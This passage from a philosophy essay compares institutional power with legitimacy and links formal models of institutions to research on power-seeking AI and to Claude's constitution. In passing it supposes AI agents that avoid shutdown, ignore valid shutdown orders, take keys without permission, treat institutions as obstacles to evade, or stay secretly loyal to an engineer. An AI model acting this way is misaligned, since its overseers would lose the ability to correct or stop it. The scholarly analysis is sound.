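Acceptance may nevertheless do more than reveal people's attitudes. Searle argued that one can derive an obligation from purely factual statements about an institution. Hindriks (2012), in *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, reconstructs the argument using money:

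1. Americans collectively accept that notes issued by the Federal Reserve are money, so in the United States they are money.
2. This money is legal tender, which by definition a creditor has to accept in payment of a debt.
3. If a debtor offers such a note, the creditor is therefore obliged to take it.

Hindriks finds the argument valid, but it needs the premise that collective acceptance can create obligations without moral principles. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert defends this premise and holds that the resulting obligations are social, not moral. Michael Bratman thinks shared intentions create an obligation to keep a promise only when combined with the value people place on assurance.

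If Gilbert is right, Eastdale's residents may owe one another the levy because they accepted the charter together. This reasoning does not apply to a Westdale resident who never joined in. Even if Eastdale's residents have a social obligation to pay, the council may still lack a moral right to enforce payment.

### Scoring rules against values

In their work on value-aligned norms, Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra judge rules by their results. A modeller chooses a value such as equality, simulates a society under different sets of rules, and scores each set by how well the outcomes serve that value.

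Suppose a council has 120 units of water to divide among three farms. One rule gives each farm 40 units. Another gives them 60, 40 and 20, which produces a larger total harvest because the farm with the best soil gets the most water. If the modeller measures equality as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, the first rule scores 1 and the second about 0.78. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how much weight somebody gives to equality and to output.

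Such scores could matter to legitimacy under Raz's theory of authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons they already have. If the farmers already have reason to share the water equally, a council whose rules achieve this has some claim to legitimacy that its charter doesn't show.

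But Westdale's officers could adopt the same water rule and get the same score. Rost cites David Estlund's warning against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives somebody a right to rule. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. Westdale's residents might therefore be unfree even under benevolent officers who make excellent water rules, because they have no means of stopping those officers.

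In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI systems that rank speech or filter job applicants. He uses "alignment" for whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, and "legitimacy" for what gives someone the right to set and enforce those objectives. He concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a legitimacy crisis. His main evidence is social media, where platforms made it far easier for people to speak and organize but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the conditions for being seen and heard.

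Following his reading of the political theorist David Beetham, Abiri treats legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful. The history of the platforms therefore supports a claim about descriptive legitimacy, namely that people may not regard a system's power as rightful even if it performs well. An argument like Estlund's or Pettit's is needed to show that a well-aligned system may lack authorization even when everybody is happy with it.

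### Encoding democratic procedure

Jeremy Pitt and the political theorist Josiah Ober have worked on encoding democratic procedure so that a program can check whether a group made its decisions democratically. Their work goes further than Ostrom's principle that the people affected by the rules take part in changing them. According to Rost's summary, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that legitimate law must be traceable to communication among free and equal citizens. A record of who could speak and vote would be part of that trace.

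Suppose Westdale's officers let the residents elect the council and amend the charter, and then send the soldiers home. Many people would say that Westdale now governs itself. This is a strong case for procedure, because it suggests that a bad beginning need not count against an institution forever. A program could verify that the residents hold these powers and have used them, but not that nobody threatened the voters at home, or that it was right to exclude the farmers downstream, whose water the council also controls.

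A vote also cannot show that votes ought to decide. Suber quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought it circular to justify majority rule by the fact that the majority wants it.

Majority rule can refer to more than one procedure. Herzig and Lorini present a puzzle from Pettit about three judges deciding whether to admit a student to a PhD program. All three accept the rule that she should be admitted if and only if she is good at both mathematics and English writing.

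| | Good at mathematics? | Good at English writing? | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The student gets in if the judges vote on each subject and then apply the rule, but not if they vote directly on admission. Herzig and Lorini show that the committee contradicts itself if it accepts the rule and the majority view on all three questions. A designer therefore has to choose which questions to put to a vote, and could defend either choice as majority rule.

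Abiri doubts that good procedure is enough to legitimate the power of private companies, because he argues that it cannot replace authorship by the public. Meta set up an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions, much as a court does. In his view, such a body can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not the company's holding that power at all.

John Rawls's account of legitimacy illustrates what a fuller formalism would have to include. As Rost summarizes it, political power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. A modeller could turn this into a condition on the council's power:

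```
holdsAt( pow(council, set_levy) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( endorsable(charter) = true, T )
```

The program now needs a value for "endorsable", which a list of past events does not supply. Even a unanimous vote shows only what people did endorse, perhaps out of fear or ignorance. Somebody has to judge which citizens are reasonable and what they could endorse, then enter the answer. The disputed premise is now the line that calls the council's charter endorsable, rather than the line that names the council.

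### What a finding of validity is still worth

People who build these formalisms can accept the whole argument and still defend their work. Rawls's principle requires power-holders to follow a constitution, and it requires that constitution to deserve endorsement. The first requirement is largely a matter of validity. Suppose Eastdale's charter requires a vote of the whole council to change the levy, and one councillor doubles it on her own. She has exceeded her power, however admirable the charter is, and a program can detect this. Under Rawls's principle, that is enough to show her act was not a legitimate use of power.

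Legitimate authority does not always require validity. A passer-by who directs traffic around a crash holds no office, but drivers who follow her signals avoid collisions more reliably than those who ignore them. On Raz's theory, she may have legitimate authority over the drivers for as long as that is true.

Validity is also easier to check than legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may know that ancient Athenian law included ostracism without knowing whether the punishment was justified. People with opposed political philosophies can agree on whether Sven held a valid certificate when he signed a contract. An auditor can report that an official exceeded her powers without deciding what makes a government legitimate.

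Finally, writing an institution in a formal language can expose the premise people disagree about. In the program for Ann's meeting, a single line makes her the chair. A Westdale resident who reads the council's code could find the line that makes the officers the council and challenge it, instead of disputing each levy separately. She would still need an argument that the officers have no right to rule and a way to get the line changed.

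## Why this work and research on power-seeking AI have rarely met

Turner and colleagues took their definition of power from philosophy. They used the "dispositional" view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, citing Faridun Sattarov's *Power and technology* (2019). This is the only work they cite on the concept, although Jones and Sergot's logic of institutional power was more than twenty years old by 2019.

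The reference lists of three papers show the same separation from both sides:

| Paper | Entries | Works looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 38 | Jones and Sergot, Artikis, Boella | None |
| *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* | 39 | Turner, any work on empowerment | None |
| Marino and colleagues (workshop paper) | 17 | Turner, any work on empowerment | None |

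Three lists are a small sample, and the last two come from the same four researchers. The lists are evidence of a gap but don't show how wide it is. The four researchers follow AI safety but don't cite the measures of power that safety researchers have developed. Their workshop paper cites a study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete and a survey of open problems in AI governance, and their other paper mentions a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform.

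None of these papers explains why it leaves out the other literature, so any explanation has to be inferred from their aims.

### Objects, mathematics and venues

Turner and colleagues were responding to critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Some of these critics thought that fears of power-seeking machines came from treating machines like people. Turner and colleagues wanted to show that the tendency to seek power follows from the structure of an environment. That would have been harder to show with a definition of power that depended on offices and courts, although they don't say this influenced them.

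Their theorems also concern a single agent. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. Hohfeld's powers always relate two parties, so they cannot exist in a world with one agent, where there is nobody to appoint it or be bound by its signature. Artikis and colleagues, by contrast, modelled many agents but could not inspect their internal workings, so they wrote rules about observable conduct and left goals out.

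This seems to me the best explanation for the 2019 paper, but it doesn't cover later work. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes whole populations but still gives no weight to how anyone acquired an ability.

The mathematics is less of an obstacle than it looks. Suppose an agent can go left to state A, or go right and choose between states B and C, and then stays in the state it reaches forever. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A patient agent does best by going right in the four cases where the 3 is at B or C, and by going left in the other two. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states the general result that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions.

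The proof works by swapping rewards between states, so it treats the states as interchangeable, whereas a logic of institutional power has to distinguish between agents. If a clerk signs in place of the head of department, for example, the signature is void.

But the underlying models are similar. Without its rewards and probabilities, a Markov decision process is a transition system like the one Artikis and colleagues used for the contract-net protocol. Marino and colleagues also include probabilities. They model an attack in table football as a pass from defence to midfield, a pass from midfield to attack, and a shot. With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, these three steps succeed 50%, 30% and 30% of the time, so an attack scores in 4.5% of cases. When they add an opposing team, the model becomes a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process with no choice of actions.

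They then calculate each player's power using the Shapley–Shubik index. For a team of four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, with no opponents, each attacker gets 0.224 and each defender 0.052. The main difference from POWER is that they measure power over one outcome, scoring, while Turner and colleagues average over many possible objectives. Either group could have used the other's work without learning much new mathematics.

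Different venues are a more plausible obstacle. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* mostly cites work on logic, law and business processes, while Turner and colleagues mostly cite machine learning. But Turner and colleagues also cite a reinforcement learning paper from AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, so sharing a conference evidently isn't enough to make researchers read each other's papers.

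### Rules that people have to write by hand

Institutional formalisms require somebody to write down who can do what. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe how a similar requirement limited the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers collected "if–then" rules from specialists, and the systems failed when a question fell outside those rules. Adding rules was slow and largely manual, a problem known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

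Bădică and colleagues are not discussing norms or institutional power, so applying their point to these formalisms is an inference, but a reasonable one given how easily van Binsbergen and colleagues' code for a simple auction diverged from its description. Their point could explain why engineers who build language-model agents have ignored the formalisms. It explains less convincingly why theorists did, because the theory of POWER doesn't scale easily either. Turner and colleagues limit their results to optimal agents and acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

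Language models may make explicit records more useful. Bădică and colleagues point out that an expert system had a "tell" function, which permanently added a fact to its database, while a language model has no equivalent. In their example, a user tells a model that Costin Bădică, one of the paper's authors, is the new CEO of Google. The model can use this in the current conversation, but it doesn't affect the next user's conversation.

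Appointments and dismissals often change institutional facts, such as who is CEO. An Event Calculus program needs one new entry to record a dismissal, and it then treats the former CEO's later orders as void. If a company used training to specify who is in charge, it would have to retrain its model after every dismissal. In practice, the company would keep the record outside the model and would then need rules for who can change the record.

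### Is the gap justified?

The two fields also address different threats. Researchers designed normative multi-agent systems for members who bid late, fail to pay or take too many fish. Researchers on power-seeking worry about an agent that could replace the institution and would tend to avoid shutdown, as the optimal agents studied by Turner and colleagues do.

On this view, the gap is justified. A shutdown order can be valid and still have no effect on an agent that controls the power supply. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* itself supports this by proving that new rules never remove old abilities. A safety researcher who wants to know whether people could stop a superhuman agent has little to gain from a more precise record of who holds which institutional power.

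A researcher also has to decide what counts as seizing power. In Turner and colleagues' sense, one action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with higher POWER. If a company uses an AI system to run a warehouse, the system seeks power in this sense whether it accepts the keys from the company or copies them from a manager's desk without permission. A test that flagged both actions would flag every system that accepted the access its job required. Azarm and colleagues avoid this problem in their SysAdmin benchmark by listing privilege escalation "without authorization" as a sign of power-seeking. The term "AI-enabled coup" likewise presupposes a government entitled to stay in office.

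Both arguments are partly right, the first about prevention and the second about definition. How much the definition matters depends on the agent. If an AI system could overpower everyone, a valid appointment wouldn't make it safe, so researchers have good reason to measure its total ability. But an AI administrator that companies use today needs extensive access to do its work. Limiting its total ability could make it useless, so somebody has to specify which uses of that access go beyond the job.

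### Where the fields have touched

An early point of contact came from law and economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. Neither can cover every situation, but people manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a removal worker paid by the box will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The paper proposes research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

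In this argument, institutions mainly supply missing duties. Institutional power adds the question of who can waive them. The vase's owner can release the worker from the duty to protect it, but a passer-by can't. A system that had learned only "don't break vases" would have no way to determine whose permission to accept. The comparison with contracts was also slow to spread, even among people who knew its authors. Turner and colleagues cite three papers that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, but not the one that makes this comparison.

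By 2025, researchers on multi-agent systems were openly criticizing the developers of language-model agents. Bădică and colleagues warn that these developers may abandon decades of established principles, and they quote earlier critics who accuse them of "reinventing the wheel". They agree with others that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for an old field. They also report a concern that many systems sold as multi-agent lack real autonomy or social interaction.

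These critics have a stake in the matter, since the neglected field is their own. Their complaint also covers much more than institutional power. They name seven scholars who laid the foundations of multi-agent research, but Jones, Sergot, Artikis and Boella are not among them, so an engineer who took the advice and read those seven might still never come across a counts-as rule.

Some proposals from 2026 explicitly include authority. Pierucci and colleagues' *Institutional AI* is a partial exception to the gap because it cites Turner's theorem in its case for electronic institutions. Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) starts from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, giving sixteen kinds of institution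 that a society of AI agents should have. One of them is "Authority and Legitimation", under the political function.

Ruan applied this scheme to OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents that find each other and interact over the internet without a central controller. He divided each of the sixteen cells into four again and checked public evidence for each of the 64 items. At most about twelve (19%) were present. He found technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and no coordination between the cells. The political function and the preservation of values were the weakest.

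The scheme is a checklist that can be used to show that a society of agents has no body responsible for authority. It doesn't define what makes an agent's act valid, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular agent had the power to expel another. Parsons's theory also doesn't fit every agent. Ruan is trying to close the gap between the two fields, but concedes the argument for it, that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around and that enforcement would have to rely on incentives and cryptography.

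### Legitimacy in Claude's constitution

AI developers already use the distinction between valid and legitimate power, but they express it in ordinary prose. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. Rules in an electronic institution block an act or punish it afterwards, whereas a constitution used in training is supposed to influence what the model tries to do.

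*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such a request could be valid under the company's own rules, for instance because the right executive had approved it, but according to the passage Claude should still refuse.

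The January text suggests three questions for judging legitimacy:

- **Process:** did someone gain the power by means widely recognized as fair, or by fraud, coercion, deception or getting around the law?
- **Accountability:** is the power subject to meaningful checks, and can others contest or undo it later?
- **Transparency:** does the holder act openly, or rely on concealment?

These questions catch cases that the formal tests missed. The treasurer who won a valid vote by lying fails the first question. The monarch who lawfully abolishes parliament's power to make rules fails the second, because nobody could reverse the decision. An AI system in the defence ministry that is secretly loyal to its engineer fails the third, but only if somebody discovers that loyalty.

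The accountability question would be the easiest to formalize, at least in part. A program that tracks powers can list who has the power to remove an official or reverse a decision, and can report when a proposed change would leave that list empty. It can't determine whether those people would dare to use their powers. The process question is harder because it depends on what people widely recognize as fair, which is a matter of descriptive legitimacy. People who hold power and those subject to it may disagree about this.

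The three questions also apply to the constitution. In the current text of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all other guidance and training consistent with it. In the formalisms' terms, it is close to a root authority. The constitution covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models built for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

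The document is fairly transparent, since anyone can read and reuse it and Anthropic promises to be open about ways in which Claude's behaviour departs from it. Anthropic says that many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models, but contributing to a text is different from having the power to approve or reject it. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour lies. The article also mentions Alan Rozenshtein's view that the text is less a legal charter than a "character bible". If he is right, the word "constitution" is misleading, because a description of a character doesn't give anyone powers or limit those of its author.

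Accountability is the weakest point. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, by Meta's Oversight Board, argues that the document gives directions to the model but gives users no assurances and no way to object if it fails to protect them. The Board wants checks on Anthropic as well as on Claude. In Hohfeld's terms, users would need powers, such as a power to bring a complaint that Anthropic has to answer. The instruction that Claude refuse illegitimate requests is some check on Anthropic, but Anthropic also writes that instruction and trains the model.
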